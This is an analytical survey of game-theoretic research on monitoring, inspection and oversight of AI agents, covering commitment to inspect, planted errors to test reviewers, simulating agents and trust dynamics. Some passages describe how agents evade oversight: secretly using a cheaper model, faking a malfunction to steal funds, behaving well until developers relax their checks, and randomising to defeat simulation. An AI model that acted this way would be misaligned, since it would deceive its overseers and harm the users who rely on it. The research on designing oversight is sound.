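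A 2003 result by Elchanan Ben-Porath and Michael Kahneman covers the case where a violation is visible only at the moment it happens and the agent cannot see inspections. If both sides are patient enough, random inspection can bring violations close to zero, even without a commitment to inspect. It cannot eliminate them, because the inspector would have no reason to keep looking if there were never a violation to find.

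Outsiders can help an overseer inspect at random when it has no binding commitment to do so. Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, or drawing a random sample and publishing records that anyone can verify. A software firm could let a customer randomly select which pull requests to review, then publish each review. The agent's developer could compare the selection with the published reviews to see whether any were skipped. This would work only if the customer kept making the selection honestly and somebody read the reviews closely enough to notice empty ones.

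### When surprise helps

Even an overseer who can commit to random inspections should sometimes announce the dates in advance. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) study a long project that ends in either a success or a disaster. The principal commits to an inspection policy and fires the agent if an inspection reveals shirking. Inspecting on fixed dates costs the principal least if the agent's work mainly brings success closer, as a startup founder's does, while random dates cost least if the work mainly prevents a disaster, as a bank's risk management does.

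The difference arises because shirking changes how long the project lasts. Suppose honest work has a 50 percent chance of success each month and shirking has none. An inspection planned for the end of month two takes place only if the project is still running, which has a 25 percent chance if the agent is honest. The principal could instead plan the inspection for the end of month one with probability 1/3 and month three with probability 2/3, at the same average cost. The fixed date deters shirking better, because a shirker never finishes and so collects two months of pay under the fixed date but an average of 2.33 months under the random ones.

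Now suppose that honest work keeps a project going indefinitely, while shirking has a 50 percent chance of wrecking it each month. Inspecting every two months costs as much in the long run as inspecting after gaps of either one or three months, chosen with equal probability. A shirker lasts 1.5 months on average under the fixed schedule and 1.375 under the random one. The random schedule shortens the average because an early inspection usually finds the shirker still there, while a late one often comes after the project has failed.

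If inspections are unreliable, it is better to space them out, because a second inspection soon after a clean one is unlikely to give a different result. Ball and Knoepfle find that if inspections miss a lot, fixed dates are best even for preventing disasters. If inspections are more precise, the best way to prevent disasters is to wait a fixed period after each inspection and then hold the next one at a random time.

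Ball and Knoepfle assume that the overseer can commit, but their result probably means that commitment matters less for some kinds of work. Where inspecting on fixed dates is cheapest anyway, an overseer who cannot credibly promise random inspections loses little, as long as the agent can see that the inspections happen.

### Cycles of trust and oversight

An overseer may be unable to impose fines and have no reputation for vigilance to protect. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models an overseer that can only approve or withhold resources, like a donor deciding whether to keep sending aid. The overseer inspects to check whether the recipient still meets the conditions. Its decisions depend only on how much it currently trusts the recipient, so it isn't punished for skipping an inspection.

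After every inspection, the donor stops inspecting for a while. If the inspection went well, the donor approves payments without checking, the recipient makes no effort, and the donor's trust declines because it knows that standards tend to slip. Once the donor is uncertain enough, it starts to inspect at random. If an inspection goes badly, the donor stops paying. The relationship may then end for good, with no effort and no more inspections, or the recipient may work at full effort until the donor is hopeful enough to inspect again, this time at a predictable moment.

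Both outcomes can be equilibria of the same game. The recipient has reason to reform only if it expects another inspection, and the donor has reason to inspect only if it expects reform. Achim and Knoepfle find that communication from the recipient can help the two sides recover from low trust. It does not help when trust is high, because their interests are then too far apart.

They see similar patterns in practice. The US workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between consecutive inspections. Aid to Pakistan and Kenya has gone through rounds of rising corruption, frozen funds, reform and resumed payments.

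The wish to know leads to some inspection even without commitment, but there are still long stretches when nobody checks and the agent slacks off. A donor who could commit might inspect at a steady rate, even when it already knew the answer, and the recipient would then work all the time.

### Contracts for work delegated to AI

A customer who buys work from an AI company can write its plan for checking that work into the contract. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) study a company that may secretly answer with a cheaper model than the customer wants. The customer first sees a rough signal that costs nothing, such as the length of the answer, and can then pay for a closer evaluation. An adaptive contract specifies which answers the customer will evaluate closely and how much the customer will pay the company in each case. The customer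 can withhold payment but cannot fine the company.

In one example, a good model costs the company 1 to run and is worth 2 to the customer. A bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. The customer can't tell from the free signal which model the company used, and an evaluation that shows this costs the customer 1. A customer who always evaluates and pays the company 1 for good work therefore spends 2 to get something worth 2, and gains nothing.

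If the contract binds the customer to evaluate at random, it can pay only for answers that pass an evaluation and raise the payment to make up for the missed ones:

| Chance of evaluation | Payment for an answer that passes | Average payment | Average evaluation cost | Customer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

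The company earns just enough on average to use the good model in every row. The customer can always gain a little more by evaluating less often and paying more, so there is no best contract. But a customer that never evaluates gains nothing, because the company switches to the bad model. Evaluating very rarely and paying a lot is Becker's recommendation with huge rewards in place of huge penalties, and Saig and colleagues consider it just as unrealistic. The payments would exceed any budget, and a company with even a slight dislike of risk would refuse the deal.

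A best contract provably exists again under either of two restrictions. One is that an evaluated answer may never earn more than an unevaluated one, which suits cases where evaluation mostly finds faults. In the example, a customer who evaluates half the answers must then pay 2 for all good ones, evaluated or not. Including evaluation costs, the customer spends 2.5 on average, more than the 2 it would spend by evaluating everything. Rare checks no longer save money, because the customer now pays the large reward almost every time.

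The other restriction is that the customer can commit to the payments but not to how often it evaluates, so it must be willing to evaluate when the time comes. In the example, evaluating a good answer costs the customer 2, including the payment to the company. If an unevaluated answer earned the company nothing, the customer would skip the evaluation and pay nothing. The customer must therefore promise at least 2 for every unevaluated answer, so that it saves nothing by skipping. Ahmadzadeh's regulator makes its inspections credible in much the same way, by setting a limit so strict that uninspected firms close.

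Under either restriction, the customer in this example does best to evaluate everything and gains nothing. Saig and colleagues found other cases in which random evaluation still saves money. They also proved that committed random evaluation never saves more than the cost of evaluating every answer.

One test of adaptive contracts with fixed evaluation rules used existing data about three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. The best contract called for evaluating only short answers. It paid 47 cents for a short answer that beat a reference answer and 3 cents for any long answer. The customer gained 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective evaluation. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) extends this work to subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services, where use has no fixed end.

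All these contracts need someone to enforce them. A customer who owes 2 for an unevaluated answer could claim to have evaluated it and found it worthless. A court or a trading platform would then have to check whether the customer had evaluated the answer and what they had found, and that check would also be costly.

### Paying people to stay alert

The evaluator is often an employee or contractor, who must be worth paying and must actually check the AI's work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that meeting both conditions gets more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Wharton's summary of their research, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

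Suppose that reading an AI system's answer properly costs a reviewer $1 in effort and lets them correct any error. The firm cannot see whether the reviewer reads, so it pays a bonus for each answer that turns out to be correct. If one answer in ten is wrong, reading raises the chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $10 to make reading worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, it must be at least $100, and if one in a thousand is wrong, at least $1,000. The firm pays this bonus for nearly every answer, including the many that would have been correct without a reviewer.

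Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise the result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. For any payment that rises in proportion to accuracy, the average cost of keeping a reviewer attentive grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Checking only a random sample of the reviewer's answers does not help. More complicated bonuses based on accuracy cannot avoid the problem either, but their proven minimum cost grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a reviewer indifferent to risk. When errors go from one in ten to one in a thousand, 1/p rises a hundredfold and its logarithm only threefold. The paradox may therefore be much milder under a more complicated bonus than under a proportional one, though proving a minimum does not establish that any scheme achieves it.

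According to Wharton, a firm in this position may rationally delay adopting better AI, go without human review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The firm is better off with AI that fails predictably at certain tasks, because reviewers can concentrate on those tasks.

As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose making some errors on purpose. The firm secretly replaces a small share of the AI's answers with wrong ones, called sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. If it replaces 5 percent of answers, a $20 bonus makes reading an answer worth $1 to the reviewer on average. The firm then pays about $1 per answer in bonuses, however rarely the AI itself is wrong. Under the accuracy bonus, it would pay almost $1,000 per answer when one answer in a thousand is wrong.

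Paying reviewers bonuses for catching planted errors works only if they cannot tell planted errors from real ones. A firm can plant errors by altering the AI's output, but the changes have to look like mistakes the AI would make. It can also reuse real mistakes that people corrected earlier, which are realistic but may be too few. If reviewers learn to recognise planted errors, they can earn every bonus while missing the real errors.

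### Testing the monitor

Planted errors are one case of a general solution that the economist David Rahman proposed in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010). He describes a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. If she pays him only for reporting a mismatch, or only for reporting a match, he will make that report without counting. If she pays him the same either way, he has no reason to lie but also no reason to count.

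In Rahman's solution, Ann occasionally takes money from the till without telling Bob. She pays him on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none, so he has to count to be sure of his wage. Airport security agencies similarly send fake weapons through their own checkpoints.

He also works out the payments for a firm with a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The owner secretly tells Friday to work most of the time and be idle the rest, and Robinson has to report which he did. Suppose Friday works 90 percent of the time and looking takes Robinson effort worth $1. The owner pays Robinson $1.11 for correctly reporting work, $10 for correctly reporting idleness, and nothing for a wrong report. If Robinson looks, he earns $2 on average, or $1 after subtracting the effort. If he doesn't look and always reports work, or always reports idleness, he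 also earns $1 on average. He is therefore no better or worse off looking, and slightly higher pay would make looking his best choice.

The owner loses some of Friday's output this way, but could avoid the loss by giving an instruction that doesn't affect output. Rahman suggests telling Friday to change the colour of his socks. The rarer the tests, the larger the reward for passing one must be, with no upper limit. The scheme fails if Friday tells Robinson what his instructions were.

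Making Robinson the owner would not solve the problem. If he had to pay Friday out of his own pocket, he would never verify Friday's finished work, because verifying it would only oblige him to pay. Rahman's argument here assumes that the two will not meet again, so Friday cannot punish Robinson for failing to verify.

The owner therefore has to be a third party, and Rahman assumes that this third party commits to the contract in advance. Once Bob believes that Ann tests him, he counts the till every night, so she is tempted to save effort by no longer testing. In the firm with the planted errors, stopping would also save about $1 per answer in bonuses.

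A monitor can notice missing tests more easily than an agent can notice missing inspections. Suppose a firm promises to plant errors in 5 percent of the answers its reviewers check, and to pay a bonus for each one found. A careful reviewer finds every planted error, and the chance of a hundred answers containing none is only 0.6 percent. If she has earned no bonus after a hundred answers, she has good reason to think that the tests have stopped. The firm therefore cannot stop testing for long without careful reviewers noticing. They would find it harder to notice if the firm kept up the tests but made the planted errors easier to spot.

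### Rewarding auditors who find nothing

A government that relies on private auditors to check AI companies has to decide what to pay them for. *Both eyes open* (2023) compares two schemes. A bounty rewards an auditor for each unsafe company it catches. A "vigilant incentive" pays every auditor from the start, and the government takes the payment back if it later discovers wrongdoing at a company the auditor was responsible for.

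A bounty for detecting wrongdoing fails to reward thorough auditing if companies adapt to their auditors. A company with a thorough auditor behaves safely, so the auditor never collects a bounty to cover the cost of its thoroughness. A company with a careless auditor takes risks, and the auditor may collect a bounty by finding some of them by chance. Under the vigilant incentive, the thorough auditor keeps its payment because there is no wrongdoing to discover, while the careless one may lose its payment over risks it missed. But if companies are reckless no matter who audits them, even a good auditor can miss something and lose the payment.

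Under this scheme, the government has to find violations that the auditors missed. Suppose a thorough audit costs the auditor 3 more than a careless one, and the government discovers one in ten of the violations that careless auditors miss. The auditor must then stand to lose at least 30. If the government discovers only one in a hundred, the amount rises to 300. The same reasoning gave the minimum inspection rate of b/g in the inspection game.

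To discover even one in ten missed violations, the government may have to audit the auditors, and it will find nothing as long as they do their work well. It is then in the same position as the firm with months of clean pull requests. The government can spend less on checking where missed violations come to light on their own, but it took two crashes for that to happen with the 737 MAX.

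## What changes when monitoring becomes cheap

Prepaid reviews, fixed schedules and bonuses for reviewers are all ways to keep up oversight when reviews are expensive. The alternative is to make reviews cheaper. An AI system can read a pull request in minutes, and if a review cost little enough, a firm might never be tempted to skip one.

Suppose the cost of an inspection in the inspection game, c, falls from 1 to 0.1. The overseer still loses 10 from a missed violation, and the agent's benefit and penalty are still 2 and 8. Without commitment, the violation rate is c/L, so it falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The inspection rate is b/g, which does not depend on c, so it stays at 25 percent. In a thousand cases, the overseer still makes 250 inspections but catches two or three violations instead of 25. If it inspected more often, the agent would stop violating altogether, and even inspections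 that cost 0.1 would be wasted.

Cheaper monitoring cuts the overseer's loss from 1 to 0.1 per case. Commitment would still cut the remaining loss by three quarters, but that now saves only 0.075 per case, compared with 0.75 before. For an overseer with a reliable check, cheaper monitoring can therefore provide most of the benefit of commitment.

If inspections took no money or effort, the agent would comply in every equilibrium, because any violations would lead the overseer to inspect every case, and violating would then not benefit the agent. But when the agent always complies, the overseer has no reason to prefer one inspection rate over another, and the agent keeps complying only if the overseer happens to inspect at least a quarter of cases. Even a small burden, such as a minute of somebody's attention, would make the overseer prefer not to inspect. If inspecting had any net benefit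 for the overseer, it would inspect every case.

Monitoring also has costs beyond the price of each inspection. In the earlier example with false alarms, making the inspection itself ten times cheaper cuts the violation rate only from about 14 percent to about 6, because people still have to follow up the alarms. A cheap monitor may also miss more violations. One that costs 0.1 but catches only a fifth of them cannot deter the agent, and the overseer loses 8.1 per case, compared with 1 under the expensive review.

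### Running a copy of the agent first

An overseer can sometimes check what an AI agent will do before it acts by running a copy in a test environment. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study "simulation games", in which one player can give up some of its payoff to learn the other's action and then choose the best response to it.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Bobble earns more by defecting whenever Alice trusts the assistant, so she declines to use it and neither she nor Bobble earns anything.

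Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it. The game now has an equilibrium in which she simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly, while Bobble defects 7 percent of the time. The reasoning is the same as in the inspection game. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever Bobble was going to defect, so if Bobble defects 7 percent of the time, simulating is worth exactly the $7,000 she pays for it. Bobble earns $25,000 by cooperating. It earns $150,000 by defecting if she trusts it blindly and nothing if she simulates, so both choices earn it the same on average when she trusts blindly one time in six.

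The same calculation gives the outcome at other prices:

| Cost of simulating | How often Alice simulates | How often Bobble defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5/6 | 10% | $12,500 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| Nothing | 5/6 or more | Never | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Alice is paid $1,000 | Always | Never | $26,000 | $25,000 |

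Alice simulates no more often when simulation costs $1,000 than when it costs $10,000. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, in general, a lower cost changes only what the simulated player does, except at a limited number of prices where the equilibrium changes form. The simulator has to simulate just often enough to leave the other player indifferent between their options, and that rate depends on the other player's payoffs, which the cost of simulating does not affect.

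In every row but the last, the game also has a bad equilibrium, in which Bobble nearly always defects and Alice walks away without simulating. If she is already convinced that Bobble will defect, simulating would only confirm it. A lower price therefore makes cooperation more profitable but does not guarantee it. Paying Alice to simulate would remove the bad equilibrium. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, doubt that this would work in practice, because she would be tempted to do a careless analysis and keep part of the money. The programmer who took $100 to read the delivery robot's code faced the same temptation.

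Cheap simulation can help both players when a lack of trust is the only thing that keeps them from cooperating. When Alice pays to simulate Bobble, she in effect lets it commit to honesty. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if the simulated player could openly commit to one action. In these games, except those with certain ties in the payoffs, a low enough simulation cost creates an equilibrium that is also better for both players.

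### When the ability to look does harm

Simulation can make both players worse off if their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose two people could start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess would put him in jail, so he would leave it alone. Now suppose he can easily simulate her choice of password. He would steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business, and neither would earn the 100. An AI agent that holds its user's passwords, or knows the highest price the user would pay, could create the same problem if outsiders could simulate it.

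The ability to simulate the other player can also hurt the simulator. In another of their games, the simulator gets 2 and the other player gets 1 when simulation is impossible. When simulation is possible, the other player can switch to a different action, and the simulator's best response then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. Switching would be a bad gamble without simulation because the simulator might not respond in the right way, but with simulation the other player can count on the simulator to see the action and adapt. In zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation.

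Kovařík and colleagues assume that a simulation is always accurate, but they acknowledge that a company could hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real situation, which they expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents grow more capable.

### Agents that act at random

A simulation may reveal less if the agent bases its decisions on randomness that nobody else can predict. The overseer learns how likely the agent is to cooperate, but not whether it will cooperate this time. Kovařík and colleagues show in their follow-up that this can make simulation useless.

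Suppose Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot handles the deal. If the robot cooperates, they split a profit of $40,000. If it defects, Bob keeps the loan. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. If Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates, he would do better with one that cooperates 99 percent of the time, because Alice would simulate it, see that the deal was still good and go ahead. By the same argument, 98 percent is better for him than 99, and so on down. At 85 percent, the deal earns Alice an average of $2,000, just enough to cover the simulation. But she has already paid for the simulation when she decides, so she would also accept a slightly worse robot, such as one that cooperates 83.5 percent of the time and earns her an average of $200 before that cost.

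Alice can foresee that a simulation will at best reveal a robot like that, so she does not pay to simulate, and without simulating she walks away. Lowering the price does not help, because Bob can always leave her with less than she paid. He can do this because she cannot commit to acting on what she sees. If she could bind herself to reject any robot that cooperates less than 95 percent of the time, a robot that just met this standard would earn her $14,000, and simulating could be worthwhile again.

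Simulation can also become useful again if Alice has a middle option. Suppose she can register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. She and Bob then each earn $10,000 if the robot cooperates, and she loses only $25,000 if it defects. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, Alice switches to this partial trust and Bob's earnings drop, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. In the resulting equilibrium, he usually sends a robot that cooperates about 88 percent of the time and occasionally one that always defects. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes extends partial trust without simulating. When simulation costs $2,000, both are better off.

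This works only if the robot cannot tell how far Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that learning the agent's odds does not help in any game where the agent sees the simulator's choice before acting. This is a serious limitation for AI agents, which can often infer from their permissions how much their users trust them. But unpredictable randomness can protect privacy. If the business partner draws her password at random, a simulation of her won't reveal it.

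### More monitoring without less harm

Cheaper monitoring can help less than expected, even when the overseer is fully committed to it, because an agent that gets caught may find a new way to break the rules. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that can profit from harmful conduct. When the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can pay to redesign its conduct, and the regulator then has to detect the new version from scratch. Depending on the costs, the firm complies from the start, does harm until the regulator catches it once, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

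Investment in AI monitoring can stop the endless redesign only if it passes a threshold. Suppose a violation earns the firm 10 a month, each sanction costs it 20, and a redesign costs 15. If the regulator takes six months to detect each version, a redesign earns the firm 60 and costs it 35, so it redesigns every time. If better monitoring cuts detection to four months, a redesign still earns 40 and costs 35. The regulator now handles three cases a year instead of two, but the harm continues every month as before. The firm stops redesigning only when detection takes less than three and a half months.

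The firm can use AI too. If AI cuts the cost of a redesign from 15 to 5, the regulator has to detect each version within two and a half months.

Jin and colleagues also find that when there are too few people to review what an AI monitor flags, the monitor's false alarms matter as much as how intensively it detects. Suppose a monitor scans 10,000 changes, of which 100 are violations. It flags 90 of the violations and 5 percent of the clean changes, for a total of 585 flags. If reviewers have time for 200 of these, chosen at random, they will find about 31 violations. Raising the monitor's detection rate from 90 to 99 percent would increase this to about 33, while halving the false alarms would increase it to about 53.

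### Populations that learn when to check

Real overseers often check a partner less once the partner has earned their trust. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) models this habit, measuring trust by how much less a party checks a partner with a good record. Under this definition, two people who check each other every time can cooperate without trusting each other.

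In the model, pairs of players meet for an average of 50 rounds, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate. A player who wants to know what the other did has to pay for it. Each player follows one of five strategies:

- Always cooperate, without checking.
- Always defect, without checking.
- Tit-for-tat: check every round and copy the partner's last action.
- Trust-based cooperation: play tit-for-tat until the partner has built up a good enough record, then cooperate and check only one round in four. After catching a defection, go back to tit-for-tat for good.
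- Trust-based defection: cooperate until the partner is likely to have stopped checking regularly, then always defect.

The last of these strategies is designed to exploit the fourth, and Perret and colleagues compare it to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight. Players tend to copy players who earn more, so successful strategies spread.

Trust lowers the cost of monitoring because trusting players check less often. With a threshold of three rounds, a trusting player checks a reliable partner about 15 times in 50 rounds, while a tit-for-tat player checks every round. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more in any single round, tit-for-tat becomes rarer as checks get more expensive. Trust-based cooperation is the most common strategy at intermediate costs, and at high costs most players always defect. Adding the two trust-based strategies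 to the other three increased cooperation at every monitoring cost that Perret and colleagues tested, even though one of the two is designed to abuse trust. Adding them made little difference in the stag hunt, a game in which each player wants to cooperate if the other does.

Trust is more valuable when players make mistakes. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one accidental defection sets off a round of retaliation. A trusting player, who checks only some rounds, often misses the accident and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when players made mistakes in 2 to 3 percent of their actions, and they still helped at error rates of up to 10 percent. They also helped in the stag hunt when players made mistakes. But in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell when trusting players checked only 4 percent of rounds instead of 25 percent.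 An overseer can therefore check too rarely when its agent is strongly tempted to break the rules.

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the users and developers of AI systems. A developer offers either a safe system, which costs it an extra 0.5, or an unsafe one, which may lead an institution to penalise it. Users gain 4 from a safe system and lose 0.8 from an unsafe one. Some users always adopt the system, some never do, and the rest check it and stop using it if it is unsafe. Among those who check, trusting users check less after three safe rounds in a row, and distrustful users check less after three unsafe rounds in a row.

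Given these payoffs, a developer does best to stay safe if at least about 11 percent of its users check and the rest always adopt. Like the 25 percent inspection rate, this share does not depend on the cost of checking. The cost determines whether anyone wants to check. If each check costs 0.1, a trusting user does as well as one who never checks when 7 percent of developers are unsafe. If each check costs 0.5, just over half of developers must be unsafe for the two to do equally well.

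Bashir and colleagues first simulated very large populations in which successful strategies spread, with a penalty of 0.1 for unsafe systems. This is much less than the cost of safety, so the users' checks had to do most of the work. The results depended on what a check cost:

- When checks were cheap, all developers came to offer safe systems.
- At a cost of 0.5, the population went in circles. Users stopped checking while developers were safe, developers then became unsafe, and checking returned.
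- At a cost of 1, most users at first adopted without checking. Developers took advantage of this, and users then abandoned the systems altogether.

The second result is the loop that the firm and its coding agent went through, now with whole populations on each side.

Safety survived higher monitoring costs when users and developers learned from their own experience. Bashir and colleagues simulated this with Q-learning, in which each learner keeps a running estimate of what every option earns, usually picks the best one and occasionally tries another at random. With 100 users and 100 developers, enough trusting users remained at a monitoring cost of 1 to keep developers from building unsafe systems. At a cost of 1.5, more developers were unsafe. At 2.0, which is half of what a user gains from a safe system, tit-for-tat and trusting users quickly disappeared. Developers then turned to unsafe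 systems, and users stopped adopting them.

Faster learning by users and developers lowered the cost at which collapse occurred to 1.5, and combining it with less random experimentation lowered that cost to 1. When learners tried a random option 10 percent of the time, 56 percent of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Experimentation matters because, at a cost of 1, a trusting user earns less than one who adopts without checking, however many developers are unsafe. Some users kept checking only because they sometimes chose at random, and their checks protected everyone else.

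The costs at which users stopped checking in the model should not be read as estimates for real AI systems. Tit-for-tat and trusting users in the model keep bearing the cost of checks every round after they have stopped using an unsafe system, so the model overstates how costly vigilance has to be. An institution also penalises unsafe developers whether or not any user checks. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the population can settle in a state where every developer is safe and no user checks. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe and widely used AI needs both meaningful penalties and affordable monitoring. But the model leaves out the cost of discovering the violations that the institution penalises.

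### Agents that ask for review

Monitoring would also take fewer resources if the overseer knew when to look. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes an AI agent that asks for review when it needs it. The paper takes an AI system whose parameters nobody can change and adds a layer that decides, before each action, whether to "play" or "ask". At the same moment, a human decides whether to "trust" or "oversee". If the AI asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In every other case the action goes ahead, even if the human chose to oversee, so safety depends on the AI choosing to ask.

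Overman and Bayati give the AI and the human the same reward. Both lose a large amount when the system does something unsafe, and a small amount whenever the AI asks or the human oversees. Their minimum-oversight theorem says that if any pairs of policies never lead to an unsafe action, the pair with the smallest expected loss from asking and overseeing is an equilibrium among safe policies, meaning that neither player can gain by switching to another safe policy. This is because the shared reward consists only of those losses when nothing unsafe happens, so the pair that minimizes them is best for both players. If the penalty for unsafe actions is large enough, neither player can gain by switching to an unsafe policy either.

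The theorem depends on the shared reward. In the inspection game, the agent gains 2 from a violation and the overseer loses 10. With a shared reward, the AI loses exactly what the human loses, so it has no reason to hide a risky action and it benefits when the human looks wherever looking is useful. Overman and Bayati regard the shared reward as a specification that designers can build into the layer that decides when to ask. Designers must know which actions are unsafe in each situation to do this.

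The guarantee weakens quickly when interests diverge. Suppose each player also has a private reward of at most κ per step, and the AI gains by acting alone in one situation instead of asking. The human can then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each player gives to the next step relative to the current one. With γ at 0.99, a private reward of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 40. This worst-case loss is close to the penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in Overman and Bayati's first experiment.

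That experiment took place in a small grid. A simulated agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, and the researchers then put lava across the route. The human player could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. At the start of training, about 15 percent of runs ended in a violation. Within 2,500 rounds of training there were none, while the share of steps on which the agent asked and the human oversaw fell from about half to 28 percent.

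In a second experiment, language models faced tasks with missing instructions, such as placing a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without knowing what to buy or how much. After training, the AI asked for review at 99.4 percent of the risky steps and 3.9 percent of the safe ones, and the overseer stepped in at 99.8 percent of the risky steps and 2.7 percent of the safe ones. But a language model also played the human overseer, and the researchers had marked the risky steps in advance to calculate the rewards. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate when to ask for review and when to step in if they receive the same reward, but a person with other work to do may respond differently.

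Even when the human and the AI share interests and oversight is free, oversight may not prevent harm if the human does not know what a request means. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator cannot see this. She thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the move is dangerous and would lose 840 on average, and a 70 percent chance that it is safe and would gain 430. By her estimate the move gains 49 on average, so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked and overseeing were free. Asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the robot predicts that it would not change her decision, so the robot does not ask and the stack falls.

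The operator would stop the robot if she understood that it asks only when it has found a hazard. She would also stop it if she merely put the risk above about 34 percent. Tong finds that repeated interaction can raise her estimate above that level, either because she sees the results of earlier moves or because the robot's requests change her beliefs. However, she decides whether to oversee before she knows that the robot has asked, so a request can change her decision only from the next round on.

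## Monitoring out of curiosity or to learn

Overseers sometimes benefit from looking at good work, though most of the remedies so far assume they don't. An engineer may read a colleague's code because she wonders how it works. A regulator may inspect a clean factory because the visit helps it decide where to send inspectors next. In both cases looking is useful even when it turns up no violation, so a good record doesn't remove the reason to look.

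The engineer monitors out of curiosity, so she values monitoring for its own sake, apart from the value of any violation she stops. The regulator monitors to learn things that will improve its later decisions.

### Giving each look a value

The following calculation does not come from a published paper. It adds v, the intrinsic value to the overseer of each inspection, to the inspection game. This changes the effective cost of an inspection from c to c − v, and the rest of the solution stays the same.

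In the earlier example, an inspection costs 1, a missed violation costs 10, and the agent's benefit and penalty are 2 and 8. If v is 0.4, the effective cost of an inspection is 0.6. The overseer is indifferent when qL = c − v, so the violation rate is (c − v)/L, or 6 percent instead of 10. The inspection rate is still 25 percent because the agent's payoffs haven't changed. Lowering the cost of monitoring also reduces violations without changing the inspection rate.

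If v is greater than c, the overseer gains from every look whatever the agent does, so it inspects every case. An agent that violated would lose 6 each time, so it complies. Neither side has a reason to change, and the overseer keeps looking at clean work without any promise or outside penalty. (If v equals c exactly, the game is the same as with free monitoring.)

Suppose the overseer is a reviewer who counts her firm's costs and losses as her own and also enjoys looking. The firm itself does not share her curiosity, so its loss leaves out v:

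| Value of a look (v) | Violation rate | Inspection rate | Reviewer's loss per case | Firm's loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 6% | 25% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 100% | −0.5 (a gain) | 1 |

A very curious reviewer may inspect far more often than is needed to deter violations. In the last row, she inspects all 1,000 cases, when 260 inspections would be enough. The firm has no violations, but it spends as much on reviewing as it would have lost with a reviewer who had no curiosity. It would do best with a reviewer whose curiosity is just below the cost of an inspection.

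The firm could also give the very curious reviewer access to only a random 26 percent of cases. She would review all of those, and the agent would still comply. But after months of clean reviews, the firm would be tempted to cut her access further, so it would have the same commitment problem as before.

Curiosity has this effect only if the overseer also finds clean work interesting. Some reviewers enjoy catching violations more than reading code. If a catch is worth an extra w to the overseer, the violation rate is c/(L + w), as when the overseer kept the fine. With w at 10, the rate falls to 5 percent. No value of w brings it to zero, because the overseer would have nothing to catch if the agent always complied.

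### Learning only where one looks

An overseer who doesn't value knowledge for its own sake may still want to monitor in order to learn. Che and colleagues begin with New York City's search for illegal conversions, which are dwellings split into smaller units, creating a fire hazard. When inspectors followed up the complaints that seemed worst, they found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 percent of cases. After the city's analysts began combining records to predict violations, the share rose to more than 70 percent. But inspectors add new data only on the buildings they visit, so if they stop visiting a building because the data show it is safe, no new data will show that it has become dangerous.

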